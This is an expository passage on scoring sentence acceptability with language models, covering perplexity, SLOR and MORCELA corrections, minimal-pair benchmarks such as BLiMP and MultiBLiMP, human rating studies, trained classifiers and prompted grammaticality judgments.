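More than half of SLOR's advantage over perplexity comes from taking a logarithm. Perplexity and mean log probability contain the same information, but the correlation these researchers used measures how well the points fit a straight line. Perplexity stretches the differences between very improbable texts, so a few extreme values can make the fit much worse. Anyone who averages or correlates perplexities can avoid much of this problem by using their logarithms.

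When Kann and colleagues looked at each program separately, SLOR's correlation was lower, between 0.26 and 0.36. One program's outputs had an average fluency of 2.22, while the other three averaged between 1.30 and 1.51. The correlation for the combined outputs was probably higher partly because SLOR separated the most fluent program from the others, which is easier than picking out the most fluent sentences from a single program.

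The length correction was less helpful in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (Wang, Kelly and Reitter, 2019), which used 744 sentences from essays written by English learners for a proficiency test. The correlation between acceptability and unigram probability was only 0.2, which supports the idea that word frequency has little effect on people's ratings. Across six models, SLOR's correlation with the ratings was between 0.457 and 0.485, compared with 0.510 to 0.528 for the same score without the division by length and 0.250 to 0.337 for uncorrected log probability.

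Wang, Kelly and Reitter suggest that dividing by length may suit machine translations better than learners' writing. Another explanation is their unusual version of SLOR, which first converted each log probability to a number between 0 and 1 and adjusted it for spelling mistakes. A number limited to this range no longer grows with every token, so dividing it by length may introduce a new bias instead of removing one.

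The spelling adjustment also accounted for much of the improvement, raising the correlation to between 0.448 and 0.465 before any correction for word frequency or sentence length. For this kind of writing, counting misspelled words helped more than either correction in SLOR.

### Fitting the corrections to the model

SLOR applies the same corrections to every language model, although models differ in how well they predict rare words and how much context they need. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, propose a more flexible score called MORCELA:

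MORCELA = (log probability − β × unigram log probability + γ) ÷ length

β (beta) sets the strength of the frequency correction, and γ (gamma) adjusts the length correction. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues find the best values for a given model by using linear regression to predict human ratings from the log probability, the unigram log probability and the number 1, each divided by the sentence's length. They then calculate β and γ from the regression weights.

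They fitted the score to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, using Pythia and OPT models. They repeatedly fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences and measured the correlations on the rest.

| Model | Parameters | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.569 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.645 |
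| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT | 125 million | 0.74 | 13.4 | 0.606 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.61 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation was 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than the uncorrected log probability's. It was still well below 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two randomly chosen groups of people.

All the values of β were below 1, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. The best value also fell as the models got larger. Tjuatja and colleagues thought larger models might need less correction because they use context better to predict rare words. For example, a chemical name is rare in general but may be quite likely in a chemistry article. They tested this on about 100 million tokens of text and found that the probabilities from larger Pythia models generally depended less on how common each token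 was. The models whose probabilities depended least on token frequency also tended to have the lowest β and the highest correlation with human ratings.

The values of γ were all positive, so dividing by length also overcorrects. With a γ of 11.6, a five-token sentence gains 2.3 points and a 30-token sentence gains only 0.4, which partly offsets short sentences' disadvantage under perplexity. In the first table of this section, for example, adding 10 to each log probability before dividing by length would give every text the same score of −3. The fitted γ may similarly offset the high surprisal at the start of a real sentence. It could also reflect a slight preference for shorter sentences among the raters, because the regression cannot separate the two effects.

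Length mattered more than frequency in this test. For the largest Pythia model, fitting γ alone achieved about three quarters of MORCELA's reduction in squared error relative to SLOR, while fitting β alone achieved only about 4%. Fitting both worked better than fitting γ alone for every model except the smallest Pythia.

MORCELA needs human ratings to set β and γ, and the best values could differ for news articles or chatbot answers. Tjuatja and colleagues used only English sentences and warn that the values may change with larger and more varied data. Both MORCELA and SLOR also need token frequencies, preferably from the model's own training text, which many developers do not release. For the OPT models, the researchers had to estimate the frequencies from text that the largest OPT model generated.

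### What the corrections leave in

None of these scores corrects for how likely anyone is to express the sentence's meaning. The unigram log probability depends on which words a sentence contains, but not on what the sentence means. Two sentences with the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", get the same correction, so SLOR and MORCELA rank them in the same order as perplexity does.

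An odd meaning can still outweigh a grammatical error after the correction. Here are some more invented numbers for five-token sentences:

| Sentence | Log probability | Unigram log probability | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw a cat." | −20 | −30 | 55 | 2.0 |
| "I saw an cat." | −27 | −32 | 221 | 1.0 |
| "I ironed a cat." | −33 | −36 | 735 | 0.6 |

"I ironed a cat" has a log probability 13 units below that of "I saw a cat". SLOR removes the 6 units that arise because "ironed" is rarer than "saw", but not the other 7, which arise because people don't iron cats. So the grammatical "I ironed a cat" still scores below the ungrammatical "I saw an cat". SLOR also reduces the penalty for the error in "I saw an cat", because "an" is rarer than "a".

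This helps explain why SLOR could not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in Hu and colleagues' test. MORCELA may also have scored somewhat better in its test than it would on ordinary text. Its test sentences came in pairs that earlier researchers had judged equally plausible, so differences in meaning were less likely to interfere.

Correcting for meaning would require an estimate of how likely people are to express each message. Word counts can show how rare "yak" is, but not how rare a message is. The most practical substitute for that estimate is the probability of another sentence with nearly the same meaning.

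## Comparing two near-identical sentences instead of scoring one

Linguists routinely compare near-identical sentences, and researchers now use the same method to test what language models have learned about grammar. Hu and colleagues' framework gives a reason to expect this method to work, because the probability of the sentences' shared message cancels out.

### How the comparison works

The researcher writes a grammatical sentence, then changes one thing so that it breaks a rule. A language model scores both sentences, and the pair counts as correct if the grammatical one has the higher probability. The researcher reports the percentage of correct pairs out of hundreds or thousands. Random guessing would give 50%. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a grammatical sentence that is 1% more probable than its partner counts as much as one that is a million times more probable.

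In the earlier example, GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are rusty", so this pair counts as correct. "Cabinets" is a rare word and people seldom mention rusty cabinet keys, which lowers both probabilities by about the same factor. Replacing "rusty" with "corroded" in both sentences would make both less probable, but the ratio between them should stay roughly the same.

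Some differences don't cancel. By the chain rule, the ratio of 3.25 is the product of four smaller ratios, one for each step at which the model's predictions can differ:

3.25 = ("keys" against "key") × ("to the cabinets") × ("are") × ("rusty")

Only the third ratio measures subject-verb agreement. The first two come from the different nouns and may favour the faulty sentence. If GPT-2 assigned "The key to the cabinets" three times the probability of "The keys to the cabinets", the last two ratios together would have to favour the correct sentence by almost 10 to 1 for the overall ratio to be 3.25.

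*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to isolate the model's prediction of the verb. The first compares only the probability of "are" after each of the two openings. The second keeps the opening the same and compares two verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinets". This removes the difference between the nouns but introduces one between the verbs, because "is" and "are" are not equally common and "are" often follows a plural noun like "cabinets".

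Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recommend controlling for word frequency by combining both nouns with both verbs. Here are some invented probabilities for the next word:

| Opening | "are" | "is" | Ratio of "are" to "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| The key to the cabinets | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |

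After the singular "key", this imaginary model still gives "are" a slightly higher probability than "is", so it fails the simple comparison. But changing the subject from plural to singular cuts the ratio of "are" to "is" to about an eighth. Any general bias toward "are" affects both rows, so it can't explain that change. The model is sensitive to the subject's number, but not enough to make the correct verb more likely.

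When Warstadt and colleagues compared whole-sentence scores with scores for the decisive word alone, the overall results were similar, with exceptions mostly in particular models. Transformer-XL, an older network, did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences, apparently because the probabilities of the irrelevant words at the end often outweighed the higher probability it had given the correct word.

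### How researchers build the pairs

BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 kinds of construction. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. This sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. To check the labels, the researchers had about 20 people pick the more natural sentence in each of five pairs from every set. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals chose it 88.6% of the time.

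Templates make test sentences easy to generate, but the results are repetitive. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for its implausible sentences and lack of structural variety. SyntaxGym is smaller and stricter. It has about 20 handwritten examples for each of 34 constructions, and each example comes in two to four versions. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) explains that SyntaxGym scores only the decisive part of each sentence, and that a model must get several comparisons right to pass an item.

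*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages, built from real sentences rather than templates. A program finds a subject and its verb in a sentence that linguists have already annotated, then swaps in a form of the verb that doesn't agree. Before making the swap, it has to check that the language requires agreement. In the annotated Dutch text, a plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is only 16%, because a singular verb is also correct, so a pair that treated the singular verb as an error would penalise models for preferring correct Turkish.

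The automatic method limits MultiBLiMP to agreement. BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark, covers 84 narrower types of contrast, each with ten handwritten pairs and another 90 that were generated by ChatGPT and hand-checked. Native speakers also rated sentences on a seven-point scale, with each person seeing only one member of a pair. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines 493 handwritten Romanian pairs with 5,942 semi-automatic ones that people checked.

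A benchmark depends on accurate labels, and speakers don't always agree with them. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined the individual judgments for 348 BLiMP pairs. In 19 of them, at most half the raters chose the sentence labeled acceptable. One such pair is "James is pleasant to flee from" and the supposedly unacceptable "James is apt to flee from".

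QFrBLiMP, a benchmark for Quebec French, takes its sentence pairs from official advice on correct usage. In one pair, the sentence with "copinages" counts as correct and the one with the borrowed word "plugs" as incorrect. Only two of the ten models Tang and Qu tested scored the "copinages" sentence higher. The advice may well be right about good style, but failing this pair isn't necessarily a mistake in grammar.

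Tang and Qu tried using three recent language models instead of paid people to check the labels. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each sentence separately, and they flagged a pair if Gemini did not rate the intended sentence higher. Among the pairs that people had endorsed, the ten open models they tested scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. The ranking of the models barely changed, but all of them looked closer to mastering grammar than they were.

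### Accuracy by type of construction

Warstadt and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large show how much accuracy depends on the construction:

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 Large | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
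| Question words and gaps | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Words like "ever" and "any" | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

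Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. In the example, "which" has wrongly moved to the front without "bikes".

The newer open models described earlier also did much better on reflexives than on question words and gaps, and their overall accuracy on BLiMP was no higher than GPT-2 Large's 81.5%. The comparison is rough because the newer study averaged over tokens, but it gives no sign of steady progress. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on models trained on very small amounts of text, the best of which beat the much larger Llama 2 on islands by a wide margin. We know less about the strongest commercial models because researchers often can't get the probabilities they need.

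Agreement is nearly solved in English and other languages with plenty of training text. The largest Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models that Jumelet and colleagues tested got about 99% of the English pairs right and averaged 90.2% across all 101 languages. In the rarest 60% of languages, their accuracy was about 80%. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses agreement only as a control, because current models handle it well, and focuses on other points of Ukrainian usage.

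Further training as a chat assistant lowered the models' accuracy on these comparisons by about 3.3 percentage points on average. Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.8%. Researchers comparing probabilities should therefore use the version of a model from before that training, if the developer has released it.

Some scores are well below 50%, which guessing can't explain. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) mentions models that scored as low as 17% on difficult Japanese constructions. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a model trained on 100 million words consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence in nearly a third of BLiMP's 67 sets. Something other than the intended rule must be favouring the wrong sentence in these cases, perhaps the frequency of a word or phrase.

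Tokenization can still influence the comparison. Jumelet and colleagues found that a model was more likely to fail a pair if the correct verb split into more tokens than the incorrect one. Models also had smaller margins in favour of the correct sentence when that sentence had high perplexity, so pairing reduces the effect of an unusual message but doesn't remove it.

### The effect of preceding text

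These tests normally present each sentence alone, but models learn from long passages. Sinha and colleagues put the same text, up to about 1,000 tokens long, before both sentences in each pair and measured how accuracy changed in GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta.

Putting random Wikipedia sentences before the test pair had almost no effect on accuracy. Grammatical sentences with the same construction as the pair raised it by up to 20 points. Ungrammatical sentences that broke the same rule had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. About 700 tokens of them lowered the largest OPT model's accuracy by more than 70 points, so that it chose the ungrammatical sentence nearly every time. Sentences that broke other rules lowered its accuracy by at most 20 points. Shared words and similar sentence structures explained little of these changes.

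The drop can occur even when the model has learned the rule. Someone who has written "The dogs barks" and "The girls sings" will probably write "The boys walks" next, and a good predictor should predict that. In terms of the framework, the earlier sentences are evidence that this writer has a high error rate for this one rule. Perplexity will therefore penalise a repeated mistake less and less as a text goes on, and a writer who gets agreement wrong once might score worse than one who gets it wrong throughout.

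Sinha and colleagues tested only models from 2019 and 2022, with at most 6.7 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show whether the effect holds for newer models. But ungrammatical context hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones, and later models are generally better at picking up patterns from their context. I would be surprised if the effect had gone away, though its size could be quite different.

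### The dispute over fair tests

The argument over pairs began with a disagreement about GPT-3, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts. Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 models directly whether sentences were grammatical, and found that the answers were often wrong and skewed toward yes. Hu and other researchers then compared the probabilities of the same sentences in pairs. For most constructions, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in nearly all pairs. The exception was deeply nested clauses, which people also find almost impossible to judge.

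Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther replied in 2024 that this was an unfair comparison. People can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a grammatical version of it, so a model that needs the grammatical version already differs from people. And if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues answer that no probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a model that knows the grammar perfectly, because some messages are much more probable than others. Comparing two near-identical sentences holds the message roughly constant. They also argue that a fair test must suit the system being tested. Language models learn to predict text, so on this view it is reasonable to examine their predictions but unreasonable to expect a single probability to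 work like a human judgment of grammaticality.

Hu and colleagues have the stronger argument about what models know. The lack of a probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences shows that probability reflects several factors, as both groups accept, but it doesn't show that grammar isn't one of them. Li and Kim's detectors, which read a model's internal states, support this view. Li and Kim fitted the detectors to linguists' examples, then applied a fixed cutoff to single sentences from BLiMP. For the best model, this worked noticeably better than chance in 94% of the 67 sets. The fixed cutoff was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities in pairs, so judging a sentence alone does seem harder.

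Leivada, Dentella and Günther are still right that people's ratings of single sentences agree closely with linguists' markings, as the previous section described, while a model's probabilities for single sentences do not. This difference matters for perplexity because anyone who wants to grade a text needs a measure that works on single sentences, even though a different test would be fairer to the model.

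Leivada and colleagues have since raised a second objection. If the only fault in every pair is grammatical, higher surprisal will inevitably seem to track grammar. They compare this to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. If we already know that exactly one of two people has the disorder, it is probably the less satisfied one. But given any two people, a low score could have many causes. Surprisal can also rise for reasons other than grammar, and in their own experiment nonsense raised it more than reversed word order did.

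This is a good objection to inferring grammaticality from surprisal, but the pairs are still informative. The researcher already knows which rule the faulty sentence breaks and is testing whether breaking it affects the model's predictions. A model that had learned nothing related to agreement would score about 50% on well-controlled agreement pairs. An accuracy of 99% therefore needs an explanation, even if "laptops in a glass" would also raise surprisal.

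A model can score well on these pairs without having learned the rule that linguists have in mind. All the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested did fairly well when the faulty sentence lacked a gap that it needed, but failed when it had a gap that it shouldn't have. A model that had learned the general connection between question words and gaps should have managed both. Pairs also often fail to hold the message constant. "Clearly" and "ever" differ in meaning and frequency, so the pair about the truck compares more than grammar. High accuracy is most convincing when it holds across several versions of a construction and in the kind of crossed design that Futrell and Mahowald recommend.

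### Scoring a sentence against its own edits

A sentence from a text generator doesn't come with a near-identical version to compare it with. Two different outputs usually differ in meaning, so they can't serve as the pair. A human editor could correct each sentence and compare the probabilities of the two versions, but the editor would already have found the mistakes by then.

A program can generate the comparison sentences instead. LM-Critic, a 2021 grammar-correction project by Michihiro Yasunaga, Jure Leskovec and Percy Liang, generates many slightly altered versions of a sentence. It classifies the original as grammatical only if the language model gives it a higher probability than every altered version. This fits Hu and colleagues' framework well, since a sentence with one error should have a more probable correct version one edit away.

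The table below applies this comparison to sentences from earlier sections. The first and last rows use actual results from GPT-2, and the others continue the invented numbers about cats.

| Sentence | Altered version | More probable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets are rusty | The keys to the cabinets are rusty | altered | correctly rejected |
| I saw an cat | I saw a cat | altered | correctly rejected |
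| I ironed a cat | I ironed an cat | original | correctly accepted |
| I ironed a cat | I saw a cat | altered | wrongly rejected |
| The moons emerge | The moon emerge | altered | wrongly rejected |

The second and third rows improve on perplexity and SLOR, which both ranked "I saw an cat" above "I ironed a cat". Each sentence gets the right result when we compare it only with versions that have a different article. The fourth row is wrong because the edit changes the message. The program could avoid this by changing only the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and small words such as "a" and "of". But it would then miss mistakes in word choice, like "He went to the stork" from someone who meant "store".

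Limiting the edits to word endings still leads to mistakes. Making a singular noun plural reveals the error in "The key to the cabinets are rusty." But the comparison wrongly rejects "The moons emerge" when the noun is made singular, even though the edited version, "The moon emerge," is ungrammatical. There may be no list of edits that includes every correction and excludes every change of meaning.

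Edits that add or remove words also bring back the problem of length. "The old dog barked" usually has a lower total probability than "The dog barked", so a program that could delete words would reject many good sentences. Averaging over tokens can cause the opposite problem, since adding a predictable word may improve the average.

If the edits are made carefully, the percentage of a text's sentences that pass the test should measure small grammatical errors better than perplexity does. It would still not measure fluency. A clumsy but grammatical sentence would probably pass, because changing an ending or an article only makes the sentence worse.

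## Judging acceptability directly: people, trained classifiers, prompts and probes

The scores in the previous sections estimate a text's quality from its probability. Researchers can also judge the text directly by asking people, training a classifier on labeled sentences, prompting a language model to classify the text, or looking for signs of grammaticality in a model's internal states.

### Asking people

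In a typical rating study, people see one sentence at a time and rate how natural it sounds. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, used a scale of 1 ("bad"), 2 ("not very good"), 3 ("mostly good") and 4 ("good"). They took 50 sentences from Wikipedia, machine-translated each into four languages and back, and had 20 people rate each of the 250 originals and translations. Every batch of ten contained two untranslated sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't consistently rate those at 3 or above.

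People use rating scales differently. On a seven-point scale, one person might rate three sentences 1, 4 and 7, while a more lenient person rates them 5, 6 and 7. The usual correction is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and divide by their standard deviation. Both sets of ratings then become −1, 0 and 1, because the two people agree on the order and relative spacing of the sentences. Lau and colleagues used a cruder correction, moving all of a person's ratings by one point if that person's average was a full point above or below the overall average.

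Standardizing also removes real differences if people rate different material. Someone who reads only excellent sentences and someone who reads only poor ones will both have an average rating of zero. A study that compares text generators should therefore give each person sentences from all of them.

In the earlier studies of translated sentences, one person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at roughly 0.7. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real variation in usage. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked 80 English speakers whether sentences were grammatically correct, to compare their answers with those of language models. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-examined the answers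 and found that people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time, although the original study counted them as ungrammatical.

Other sentences in the study used "themselves" to refer to one person. Some people rejected these sentences, and others accepted them all. An average rating would make such a sentence look mediocre to everyone, although it is normal for one group and wrong for another.

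People also miss definite errors. Dentella and colleagues included nested sentences with a verb missing, similar to "The mouse the cat the dog chased died", which needs a verb for what the cat did to the mouse. Across all the nested sentences, people's accuracy was 47%, no better than guessing. Ratings measure acceptability, so they are only an indirect guide to grammar.

Lau and colleagues also tested whether ratings change when people read a sentence in context. They showed a second group of people the three sentences that came before each test sentence in its article, and a third group three sentences from an unrelated article. They asked participants to identify the topic of the context to check that they had read it.

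Context narrowed the range of ratings. Ratings fell by 0.08 points for sentences that averaged at least 3.5 on their own, and rose by 0.45 for those that averaged 1.5 or less. This happened with both kinds of context, so Lau and colleagues attribute it mainly to mental effort. Someone who has just read a paragraph has less attention left for the test sentence, and a sentence can average 4, the top rating, only if everybody gives it a 4.

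Distraction alone should pull the ratings of good and bad sentences toward the middle by similar amounts, but the ratings of bad sentences moved much further. Relevant context seems to have had an additional effect, since sentences consistently received higher ratings with it than with unrelated context. People may be more forgiving of a clumsy sentence when they can tell what it is supposed to mean.

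The ranking of the sentences barely changed, and ratings with relevant context correlated at 0.94 with ratings without it. Context therefore matters little for deciding which of two sentences is better, but more if a study counts every sentence above a fixed rating as acceptable.

Lau and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings with language models. The best were BERT and XLNet, which can use the words on both sides of the one they are predicting. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* gives their correlations with the ratings as 0.70 to 0.74, about as high as one person's correlation with the rest. Using both sides should help with cases like "The arrested water", where an ordinary left-to-right model gives the low probability to the wrong word. But the rated sentences were again machine translations, so the test may have been easy.

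### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

A classifier learns from labeled examples to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. CoLA, one of the collections in the earlier separation test, was designed for this purpose. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) assembled it from 10,657 English sentences in linguistics publications. The recurrent networks they trained on it did better than earlier scores based on probability, but far worse than people.

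About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a program that accepts everything is right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the program's labels and the correct ones. It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for a program that accepts everything.

Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, report that the best classifiers of the time reached about 0.7 on CoLA. They also cite a test that turned an older language model's probabilities into labels, using the cutoff that worked best. The labels were correct for 65% of one part of the test set and 71% of the other, hardly better than accepting every sentence.

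Niu and Penn object that the Matthews coefficient needs a cutoff and ignores how far each score is from it. They prefer to correlate the scores themselves with the correct labels. In one of their examples, two networks get 100% on a test of reflexive pronouns, but the correlation is 0.73 for one and 0.25 for the other. The second network's scores for good and bad sentences are much closer together.

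Researchers have made similar collections for many other languages, but the unacceptable sentences come from different sources. The Italian and Japanese versions of CoLA use linguists' examples, as the original does. The Norwegian NoCoLA and the Swedish DaLAJ use mistakes by language learners. ScaLA, which covers several languages including Danish, creates them by deleting a word from a correct sentence or swapping two of its words.

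*DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) argues that native speakers rarely make the kinds of error in ScaLA. The researchers started from a list of common problems compiled by Danish language experts, and wrote programs that insert 14 kinds of error into correct sentences. One program swaps "ligge" and "lægge", the Danish equivalents of "lie" and "lay". Others change pronouns, word endings or spelling. The researchers checked most of the error types with the help of a grammar checker and a native speaker, and estimated that about 96% of the altered sentences were incorrect. For errors involving possessives, the figure was only 80%.

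The standard version of DaLA has 3,328 sentences, half of them correct. The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients, multiplied by 100, for some of the models Barmina and colleagues tested.

| Model | Method | ScaLA (Danish) | DaLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFM Sentence Encoder Large | trained classifier | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| RoBERTa Large | trained classifier | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| ELECTRA Small | trained classifier | 70.4 | 65.4 |
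| Gemma 3 27B, before chat training | prompt with examples | 62.5 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, after chat training | prompt with examples | 60.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model | prompt with examples | 60.1 | 45.2 |

Even the small trained classifier beat the much larger models that saw only a few examples in a prompt. When half the sentences are correct, a score of 70 means about 85% of the labels are right, and a score of 45 means about 72%. Nine of the ten models in the full test did worse on DaLA than on ScaLA. The exception was the DFM model. Barmina and colleagues suggest that its specialised knowledge of Danish helped, but its DaLA score is uncertain by about seven points either way.

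These results don't show how well the classifiers would work on a new kind of text, because their training and test sentences came from the same source and contained almost the same mixture of errors. A classifier trained to detect "ligge" in place of "lægge" may not detect a missing verb in a long sentence, and it may reject a novelist's unusual word order because nothing similar was labelled "acceptable" in its training data. CoLA provides a better check with a test set from sources that don't appear in the training data, but both sets consist of linguists' examples. Anyone who wants to grade reviews or chatbot answers would still need some labelled sentences from those texts.

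### Asking a model for its verdict

The simplest automatic method is to ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. This needs no training data or access to the model's probabilities, and it works on a single sentence.

Dentella and colleagues tried this on three OpenAI models between November 2022 and February 2023. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of 80 sentences, which covered eight kinds of construction. Only 57% of the 2,400 answers were right. The models answered yes 75% of the time, although only half the sentences were grammatical.

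The second column below comes from the study. The last two follow from that column and each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Yes to all sentences | Yes to grammatical sentences | Yes to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 82% | 68% |

All three accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, so their answers gave some information. But text-davinci-003 accepted nearly everything, so its results on grammatical sentences alone would make it look excellent.

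The models also changed their answers when Dentella and colleagues repeated a question. Taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence didn't solve the problem, because it raised the share of yes answers to 85%. The models rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance on only one construction, subject-verb agreement with a misleading plural noun, as in "The key to the cabinets are".

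Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that poor answers like these don't prove that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. To answer correctly, a model also has to understand the question and report its own knowledge accurately. Similarly, people can use a rule correctly without being able to explain it.

Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 pairs of sentences from SyntaxGym and BLiMP, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They measured how often each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They also asked the models whether each sentence was "a good sentence of English", using three different wordings, and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was more probable. Comparing the sentences' probabilities was nearly always more accurate than asking.

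That comparison is not entirely fair to prompting. The probability method only has to rank two sentences, while the prompt asks the model to judge one sentence with nothing to compare it to. When Hu and Levy put both sentences in one prompt and asked which was better, accuracy rose for every model that had been doing better than chance. Probabilities were still generally more accurate, so the difference in difficulty explains only part of the gap.

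Dentella and colleagues let the models answer freely but had people press C for correct or N for not correct. In their 2024 reply, Hu and colleagues gave the models the same two options, and the bias toward yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models were still near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the original study's labels more often than people did. Part of that advantage may come from the disputed labels, since people who accept "themselves" for one person were marked wrong.

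The davinci models' answers were too poor for grading text, regardless of what the models had learned about grammar. GPT-4's result is more encouraging, but it comes from only 80 sentences.

#### Newer models

Recent studies suggest that models still have a bias toward one answer, but not always toward yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on general questions. Changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases in current models, including reasoning models, with some favouring yes and others no. Neither study tested judgments of grammar. Before relying on a model's verdicts, a researcher should therefore test it on sentences known to be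 acceptable or unacceptable, and look at the results for each group separately.

Unstable answers may be less of a problem now. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had four Llama and Qwen models rate the acceptability of "if" statements five times each, and the ratings were mostly consistent. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, as text-davinci-003 showed.

The accuracy of prompted ratings depends heavily on the construction. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for all English questions like "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and their ungrammatical counterparts. They matched for 83% of English sentences like "Which book did John read and Mary review?", but for only 29% of the Norwegian equivalents, where they were off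 by two points on average. The expected ratings were always 1 or 5, rather than averages from real speakers, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements.

In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) noticed that newer models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to answer yes when asked about single sentences, so the researchers showed them both sentences of a pair instead. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on many of BLiMP's constructions, so the researchers concentrated on the harder ones.

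Some of the mistakes came from paraphrasing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to the correct "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". In its reasoning, it had restated the faulty sentence as "A popsicle freezes only if Danielle, and no one else, admires it". The paraphrase is grammatical because it leaves out "ever", the word that caused the problem. Qwen3's low score on DaLA might have a similar cause, since restating a sentence can remove its error.

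Scheinberg and colleagues found that, on the harder constructions, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when the prompt briefly explained the relevant rule, compared with 76% when it explained an unrelated one. When the prompt included the explanations for all the constructions, accuracy was only 78%. The last figure is more realistic, because someone checking an ordinary text doesn't know in advance which rule each sentence might break.

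#### Unusual but valid sentences

Perplexity penalises parody and literary prose for being unpredictable. A chatbot could in principle do better, because it can be asked about grammar alone. None of these studies tested chatbots on parody, but several give reasons for caution.

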